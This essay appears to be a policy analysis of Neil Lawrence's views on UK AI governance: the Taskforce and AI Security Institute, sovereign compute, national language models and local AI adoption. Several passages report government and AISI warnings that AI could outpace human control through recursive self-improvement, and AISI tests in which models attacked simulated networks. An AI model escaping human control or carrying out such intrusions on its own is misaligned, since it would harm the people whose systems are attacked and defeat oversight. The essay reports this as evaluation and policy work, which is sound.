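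Lawrence and Hogarth were talking about different kinds of expertise. Hogarth said that when he arrived he found one person in DSIT with a background in machine learning research, a special adviser who had left a PhD to take the job. Lawrence was right that ministers could call on a great many experts, but Hogarth needed staff who could spend three months trying to get a model to write malware, which an adviser who attends meetings cannot do. By September he had ten such staff, some of whom could have earned ten times as much in industry.

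Hogarth had the better argument for creating the team. The AI Council, while Lawrence was a member, had itself called for a national ability to test such models. But Lawrence came closer to predicting what would happen to the team. When the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute a few months later, its safety work moved to the new institute and the search for uses of AI in public services stayed in DSIT. The body Hogarth had set up never reached the second stage of his sequence. Now called the AI Security Institute, it describes its job as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. This may well be the right job for it, because a laboratory that also had to improve call centres would probably be worse at testing models.

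### Statements about AISI since 2023

Lawrence is not known to have mentioned AISI by name in public. His views on the Taskforce are a reasonable guide to what he might think of AISI, but the organisation has changed a good deal since Hogarth's team had ten researchers, and Lawrence may have changed his mind.

Lawrence had an opportunity to comment on the AI Security Institute (AISI) in April 2026, when he appeared before the Business and Trade Committee with Wendy Hall. It was Hall who praised AISI, calling it "the best AI safety and security institute in the world". She counted it as a success of Rishi Sunak's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and hoped it would help Britain to lead in AI assurance, which involves testing products before release. She said the public was currently part of an experiment that nobody could undo.

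The last question of the session was also about AISI. Charlie Maynard, an MP who doubted that the government was taking the big risks seriously enough, asked what it should be doing with the institute and with the United Nations. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records an answer only from Hall. She spoke mainly about the UN, common standards for testing and people's right to know whether AI made what they are looking at. The chair then closed the session, which had overrun, so we can't infer Lawrence's opinion from his silence.

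Hall's praise has some outside support. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) described Britain as a global leader in coordinating work on AI safety, though they work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which has long argued for such work.

Hall admired AISI, but its testing produced evidence for a company warning that she dismissed. She told MPs that AI companies "cry wolf all the time" and gave as the latest example Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had called too dangerous to release. That same month AISI reported that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

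Lawrence agreed with her in general terms about hype, but added that AI was one of the most transformative technologies we are ever likely to see. He had opened the session by comparing governments since ChatGPT to the crowds in *Life of Brian*, a comedy film in which nervous people follow anyone who sounds like a prophet. The comparison is close to the "simplistic narratives" of 2023, but in 2026 he aimed it at the idea of a global AI race and at businesses looking for easy answers, and he didn't mention extinction.

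Lawrence touched on two subjects that safety researchers care about. One was alignment, which usually means getting an AI system to pursue what people want. He suggested asking the same of corporations, and said the large AI companies were "clearly not aligned with the interests of our citizens". The other was orchestration, in which software coordinates several AI agents to carry out a task. He called it a total game changer and said it was so easy that an 11-year-old could do it. He accepted that such systems were very powerful and came with risks, but did not say what the risks were or who should test for them.

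Broadcasters still invite him as a reassuring voice. BBC Radio 4's *Neil Lawrence on taking down the 'digital oligarchy'* introduced him as more optimistic than people who fear losing control of AI. On 29 September 2026 the Health Foundation, a charity, released a podcast episode with Lawrence as its guest, *Should we worry about AI in health care?* Its tagline asked how worried people should be about AI "after a slew of doomsday headlines".

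### The argument after November 2026

Two months later, on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers, that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with no human involved. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains why this might be dangerous. Better AI can do more research, which produces still better AI, and the cycle could outpace people's ability to measure what the systems can do and to make them safe. The primer also says that progress could slow down instead.

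Burnham was drawing on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

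Their letter also included measurements, which Woollacott (2026) reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The length of the cyber tasks that AI could finish alone had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, which raised annual growth from roughly threefold to more than fivefold. The strongest models released since then were improving faster still. OpenAI's models also broke into AISI's hardest test network, which the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had thought would hold "for a lot longer", as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

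These findings most weaken the fourth step of Lawrence's letter, the reliance on existing regulators. In 2023 none of them could have run such a test. The warning came from the specialised body that Hogarth had started, which was watching for new problems. Lawrence had asked for this monitoring without saying who would do it. His question about the Ministry of Defence has also been partly answered. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, reviewed the design of AISI's test network, so the institute has found a way to work with security experts from outside the ministry.

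The fifth step is also weaker now. "Simplistic" fairly described some of what people said in 2023, but not a letter that contains measurements and an admission of great uncertainty, or a prime minister who quoted that admission to MPs and added that it was not "all doom". Lawrence's warning is no longer a good enough reason for ministers to leave the subject alone.

But AISI's cyber results are not evidence that AI will escape human control, let alone kill everyone. The models attacked a network because the testers told them to. That is a strong reason to worry about criminals and hostile states, as Hogarth did, but only a weak reason to worry about a system with aims of its own. The case for loss-of-control risk rests on the speed of progress and the limits of current safety techniques, and AISI's directors do not treat it as settled.

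Lawrence's third step still holds within its limits, because illegal content, market power and secret algorithms are still problems and better model testing does nothing about them. His demand to know what governments should do now also still applies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails that Burnham wants the G20 to agree in 2027: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. These are aims more than rules. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, so they can still decide whether anyone else checks their work.

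Some of the government's response follows the approach Lawrence prefers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the rules for services such as health, energy and water, which existing regulators oversee, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That is five times the sum he thought was getting too much attention in 2023, but part of it goes to the kind of public services he wanted the Taskforce to visit.

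His point about absorptive capacity may prove the most important. In late November a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not finished their work. Britain had by then spent three years building one of the world's best teams for measuring what AI can do to a computer network, but Burnham still had to order an urgent review of every government department's cyber defences.

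## Lawrence on UK AI strategy, from a national language model to local adoption

Besides the testing of advanced models, the AI Council raised the idea of a British language model with ministers in December 2022. By April 2026, Lawrence was telling MPs that government should concentrate on the people who could use AI.

### The Council's two papers

The AI Council's *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022), a draft memo to ministers, called for "national and sovereign capability" in language models. The Council thought that such models could tutor pupils, summarise patients' records and answer citizens' questions, and that Britain could sell the results abroad. It also worried that within two to five years models might search software for weaknesses and write the code to exploit them. American and Chinese companies led the field, and the Council warned that if the government did nothing,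 it risked "handing the keys" to overseas firms.

The forecast about software was good, since AISI's 2026 hacking tests fall within the Council's window. The Council was vaguer about the remedy. It argued that investing in a national model would leave Britain less vulnerable, but it formally recommended only examining the options and drawing up a plan, and it gave no cost. It also wanted public contracts to help "British founded, headquartered and owned" AI specialists. Marc Warner, who ran one such company, Faculty, sat on the Council, so its members also included someone with supply-side interests.

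Lawrence led the subgroup that wrote the next paper, with Warner, Wendy Hall, Tabitha Goldstaub and the computer scientist Nick Jennings. In the AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), a briefing from April of that year, they set out seven functions for a national capability:

1. Scrutinise: test what models can and cannot do before anyone deploys them.
2. Steward: write standards for responsible development and make sure developers follow them.
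3. Grow: use public contracts and partnerships to build up British companies and attract private investment.
4. Promote: encourage adoption where society needs it, with public services as early customers and safeguards in place.
5. Innovate: provide infrastructure that researchers, businesses and public bodies can use for open research.
6. Collaborate: work with other countries so that British investment achieves more.
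7. Secure: guarantee access to the advanced models that national security depends on, and respond to new threats.

None of these requires Britain to build a large language model. The subgroup said government could own a technology, buy access to it or develop it with allies. It took these options from the 2021 review of defence and foreign policy.

For the first function, the briefing proposed a "proving ground" modelled on NACA, the American aeronautics committee founded in 1915 that later became part of NASA. NACA's engineers and pilots tested aircraft built by others, in wind tunnels and in flight, and worked with manufacturers to fix the faults they found. The comparison is useful, but the American government was buying the aircraft, which gave manufacturers a strong reason to hand them over. AI companies do not need the British government as a customer, and AISI, the nearest thing Britain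 has to a proving ground, depends on their goodwill.

### Did Lawrence change his mind?

Glenster and Gilbert (2023) went further in *Generative AI*, a Cambridge policy brief published in October 2023, calling it "unrealistic" for Britain to aim to lead the world in developing foundation models. Training one took thousands of processors at about $10,000 each, and analysts thought ChatGPT cost $40 million a month to run. Glenster and Gilbert wanted Britain to lead in applying the models instead, helped by an AI Bill and tax incentives for firms that adopted them. Lawrence signed the foreword with Diane Coyle, an economist, and Gina Neff, who studies technology and society, but they did not write the brief.

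The apparent reversal in ten months is weak evidence that Lawrence himself changed his mind, because the December memo names no authors and he was one member among many. Even a text he led did not always match his own opinion. The April briefing listed watermarking among the tools to develop, but in September he told the Lords that watermarks were a mistake. Similarly, he wrote in support of the White Paper, which proposed no AI Bill, and four months later signed the foreword to a brief that called for one.

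Lawrence probably did not change his mind about a national language model, since there is no good evidence that he ever personally wanted one. But the Council did shift its emphasis from owning a model to testing and gaining access to models while he was leading the work.

The 2022 and 2026 positions differ more clearly on where innovation happens. The Council argued in December 2022 that language models needed a critical mass of money and expertise, unlike other AI methods, which needed capability spread around. In 2026 Lawrence expected the important work to happen close to users. He told MPs that many people had based their assumptions on the need to train models, and that newer software had changed this.

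### The case for the demand side

The Business and Trade Committee began its April 2026 session by asking where Britain stood in the global AI race. Lawrence disliked the word "race". He said that a race has one winner, and that thinking in those terms would push Britain towards innovations that did nothing for its citizens, whose problems were in areas such as health, social care and education. He accepted that geopolitical rivalry was real but did not think it would solve those problems.

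He blamed the preoccupation with races partly on who advises ministers. The supply side consists of companies that sell models and infrastructure, and the demand side consists of citizens, public services and firms with problems to solve. He said supply-side interests dominated the advice reaching DSIT, and that lobbyists offered ministers partners who were "announceable".

There is some support for this. The government commissioned its AI Opportunities Action Plan from Matt Clifford, a tech entrepreneur, and the US–UK Tech Prosperity Deal came with £30 billion of commitments from large technology firms. But Lawrence went too far when he also said that "all the advice" was on the supply side. UKTN's *The AI Opportunities Action Plan explained* (2025) described a "massive push" for adoption among Clifford's proposals. MPs also heard from both sides. Microsoft, the trade body techUK and a data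 centre company gave evidence straight after Lawrence, but in June the Business and Trade Committee heard from NatWest, Somerset Council and the Federation of Small Businesses.

Lawrence thought Britain should learn from India. At the AI summit there, he had watched company leaders grow uncomfortable at having to talk about Indian farmers. India's slogan was that AI that works for India works for the world, whereas British ministers seemed to want AI that worked for Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Google. He admitted that India's message contained some propaganda, and a summit is poor evidence of what farmers received. He cited Horizon, the Post Office accounting system whose faults led to the wrongful prosecution of sub-postmasters, as a warning about central deployment.

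Lawrence said that not looking more towards Europe was a major failing of UK policy. Germany was trying to keep its established industries competitive, while Finland was trying to create start-ups with the skills left over from Nokia's decline. Their common strength was skilled people. He therefore wanted to help workers and managers learn the technology, above all in the less productive firms that earlier digital technology had left behind.

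Universities could help, but Lawrence said the system rewarded them for Nobel prizes and the cover of *Nature*. He wanted the cover of the local paper to count as much, and praised Lincoln's work with farmers and Bournemouth's with hospitals. The Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research, already gives a quarter of its marks to impact outside academia. But a university has to trace that impact to its own research, which leaves out much of the practical help a council might want.

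The technical part of his case was agent orchestration. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a search engine or a spreadsheet. Orchestration software splits a task into steps, gives each to an agent and passes the results along. For a planning application, one agent could extract measurements from the drawings, another could compare them with local rules, and a third could draft a note for the planning officer. The user gives instructions in ordinary English and can rent the models, so a small firm doesn't need to pay for training a model or employ a large team of software engineers. Lawrence imagined a nurse starting a company to help other nurses with data entry. He expected more progress over the next decade from orchestration than from the models.

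Hall challenged him on this, saying that software was now easy to build but that somebody had to check it at every step. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time and nobody corrects the failures, the whole task succeeds only about 60% of the time. A nurse would spot a wrong dose but might miss a security hole that exposed patients' records.

When an MP asked for the single most useful government action, Lawrence said it was on the demand side, such as supporting the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). He wanted the regulator to use its powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 to leave space for smaller companies, without much new legislation. He said it was "disastrous" that large firms had spread the idea that a pro-innovation regulator should be pro-big tech.

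His worry had some basis, because in January 2025 ministers had replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon UK. The regulator still used the Act in October 2025 to bring Google's search business and Apple's and Google's mobile platforms under the new regime. But it left Google's Gemini assistant out of the search decision, so those first steps barely touched the market Lawrence was talking about.

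### A planning tool for £20,000

Lawrence's most concrete example of local adoption came from the councils around Cambridge. When his team met them, it learned that staff had already formed AI clubs. The team then worked with South Cambridgeshire and the University of Liverpool on planning software that the council's own officers would deploy. He hoped Liverpool would build a business on it. Four months later, there were big announcements that Google was going to solve planning across the country, and he received an email asking what "this Google thing" meant for the project. He told MPs that his team was doing the work for about £20,000.

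His figure was plainly rough and may leave out university staff time. A pilot in one district is also much smaller than a national service. Still, £20,000 for each of England's 300 or so planning authorities would come to about £6 million, which is little for a national programme. The harder problem is that few councils have a Cambridge professor nearby to help. A good national tool could reach the rest sooner. Lawrence didn't explain how his approach would reach them, beyond wanting universities everywhere to do more of this work.

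### The computing target

In January 2025, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* accepted a target of at least a twentyfold increase in "sovereign compute capacity" by 2030. Lawrence called the Action Plan welcome but "minimal", saying it offered only about three times the computing power that Britain could expect from better processors anyway.

Lawrence did not show his working. The following sum is a reconstruction, which assumes that processors double in performance every two years:

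- **Five years, from early 2025 to early 2030:** processors improve 2^2.5 times, or about 5.7 times. Twenty divided by 5.7 is 3.5.
- **Six years, to the end of 2030:** processors improve 2^3 times, or 8 times. Twenty divided by 8 is 2.5.

So his "about three times" is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the assumed rate of processor improvement. If processors doubled every 18 months, the plan would add only a factor of two over five years.

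The comparison understates the plan because computers do not get faster as they age. The government has to buy the better processors, and the factor of three means buying roughly three times as many as it would need to replace its existing machines. The target also covers only public computing. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* sets aside over £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded computers for researchers, and counts private data centres separately.

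Even so, the plan is modest by the standards of the leading companies. Hogarth had told the Lords that the computing power behind a single model grew 100-million-fold in ten years, or about 10,000-fold in five. This gap matters a great deal if Britain wants to train rival models, but much less if it wants to apply existing ones. It is therefore odd that Lawrence complained both that the plan offered too little computing power and that it again focused on the supply side. The best way to reconcile the two complaints is to assume that public machines would serve the universities he wanted to help local firms.

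### When the models disappeared

On 12 June 2026, two months after Lawrence spoke, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reported that the company responded by cutting off all customers' access to both models. The government withdrew the order on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and access returned the next day. US restrictions also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by twelve days.

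British firms had already started building on the Anthropic models. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* concluded that if a country rents its AI from abroad, "someone else holds the off switch". The AI Council had given much the same warning in December 2022, although it was more concerned about foreign companies than about an allied government.

The episode exposes a weakness in Lawrence's argument. Staying out of a race is reasonable if the winners will sell to everyone, but less so if they can stop selling overnight. His nurse's company might own its orchestration software and still depend on an American model to run it.

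But the order covered two models, and customers could still turn to older or rival ones. A firm whose software works with several models can switch when one becomes unavailable, perhaps with worse results. Open models are harder to take away. It also helps that the price of any given level of capability has fallen fast. Many of the tasks Lawrence cares about, such as sorting planning documents, probably don't need the newest model.

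In SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*, Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting said that a business able to switch between models has "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty" while the best models stay under foreign control. A national model would solve that problem only if Britain kept it close to the best in the world, year after year. Otherwise it would be a fallback much like the open models that already exist, so the Council's warning has held up better than the idea of a national model.

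### The government's case

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July 2026 that the government was not trying to spend a huge amount of public money on a frontier language model. He said most of its effort went into adoption, and that it had moved its focus from "big tech" to "small tech". This is close to what Glenster and Gilbert recommended in 2023, and some of it resembles Lawrence's own views.

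Narayan differed from Lawrence on infrastructure. He wanted Britain first to secure enough of the parts it cannot make, such as Nvidia's chips, then to buy from more suppliers, and finally to build its own technology in selected areas such as drug discovery and chips for running models. He called AI growth zones, where the government speeds up planning for data centres, "foundational" to this. He said the zones had attracted more than £28 billion of private investment with almost no public money. He also said that without computing power in Britain, no British company could serve the NHS or national security.

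The committee's chair put to Narayan Baroness Kidron's objection that American companies gain most from the zones, including through cheap electricity. He answered that most of the value of a data centre goes to chipmakers abroad whatever Britain does, which is why he wanted to make chips here. A data centre in Britain would not have kept Anthropic's models running in June, but it would have helped firms to run open models. The zones therefore offer some protection, though less than the word "sovereignty" suggests.

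The Sovereign AI fund has up to £500 million for British companies. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, argued for backing them to keep more of the economic benefit in Britain and to gain more control when five companies own 70% of the world's AI computing power (*Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*). By 30 July the fund had bought shares in five firms. The fifth was OLIX, a chip designer that investors already valued at more than $1 billion, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*. The fund may reduce dependence on America in time, but it is still a supply-side policy.

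The evidence on adoption gives Lawrence more support. Blair McDougall, the small business minister, told the same hearing that the use of AI was "quite widespread but quite shallow". Firms had ignored an earlier subsidy for technology because it came without practical help, and they feared getting locked into a product. He was holding meetings in Downing Street with the big companies that sell AI to organise better support, and said the government needed to "enlist the tech companies". These companies know their products well but are unlikely to tell a small firm that it doesn't need them.

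### What committees have concluded since

In July 2026, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the government had "no coherent strategic framework" for technology sovereignty and that Britain could find itself "cut off at the whim of its partners", as quoted in Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that ministers had refused, on national security grounds, to list the capabilities they wanted to control. Without that list, it is hard for anyone outside government to judge whether the fund is buying the right things.

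The committee that heard Lawrence has since been given a wider remit and renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. On 18 November, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), it agreed with him that Britain must spread AI through the economy, but argued that people will not adopt what they do not trust. The MPs asked for new legislation to fill ten gaps, including powers to examine models before release and to halt dangerous ones. They also cited Hall's argument, from the April session, that Britain could lead in testing AI products.

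Lawrence had said that existing competition powers could make room for small firms without much new legislation. Those powers may be enough to address market power, but small firms also need to know who is liable when a model goes wrong. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that large developers had far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. A district council with a £20,000 planning tool is poorly placed to negotiate liability with an American AI company.
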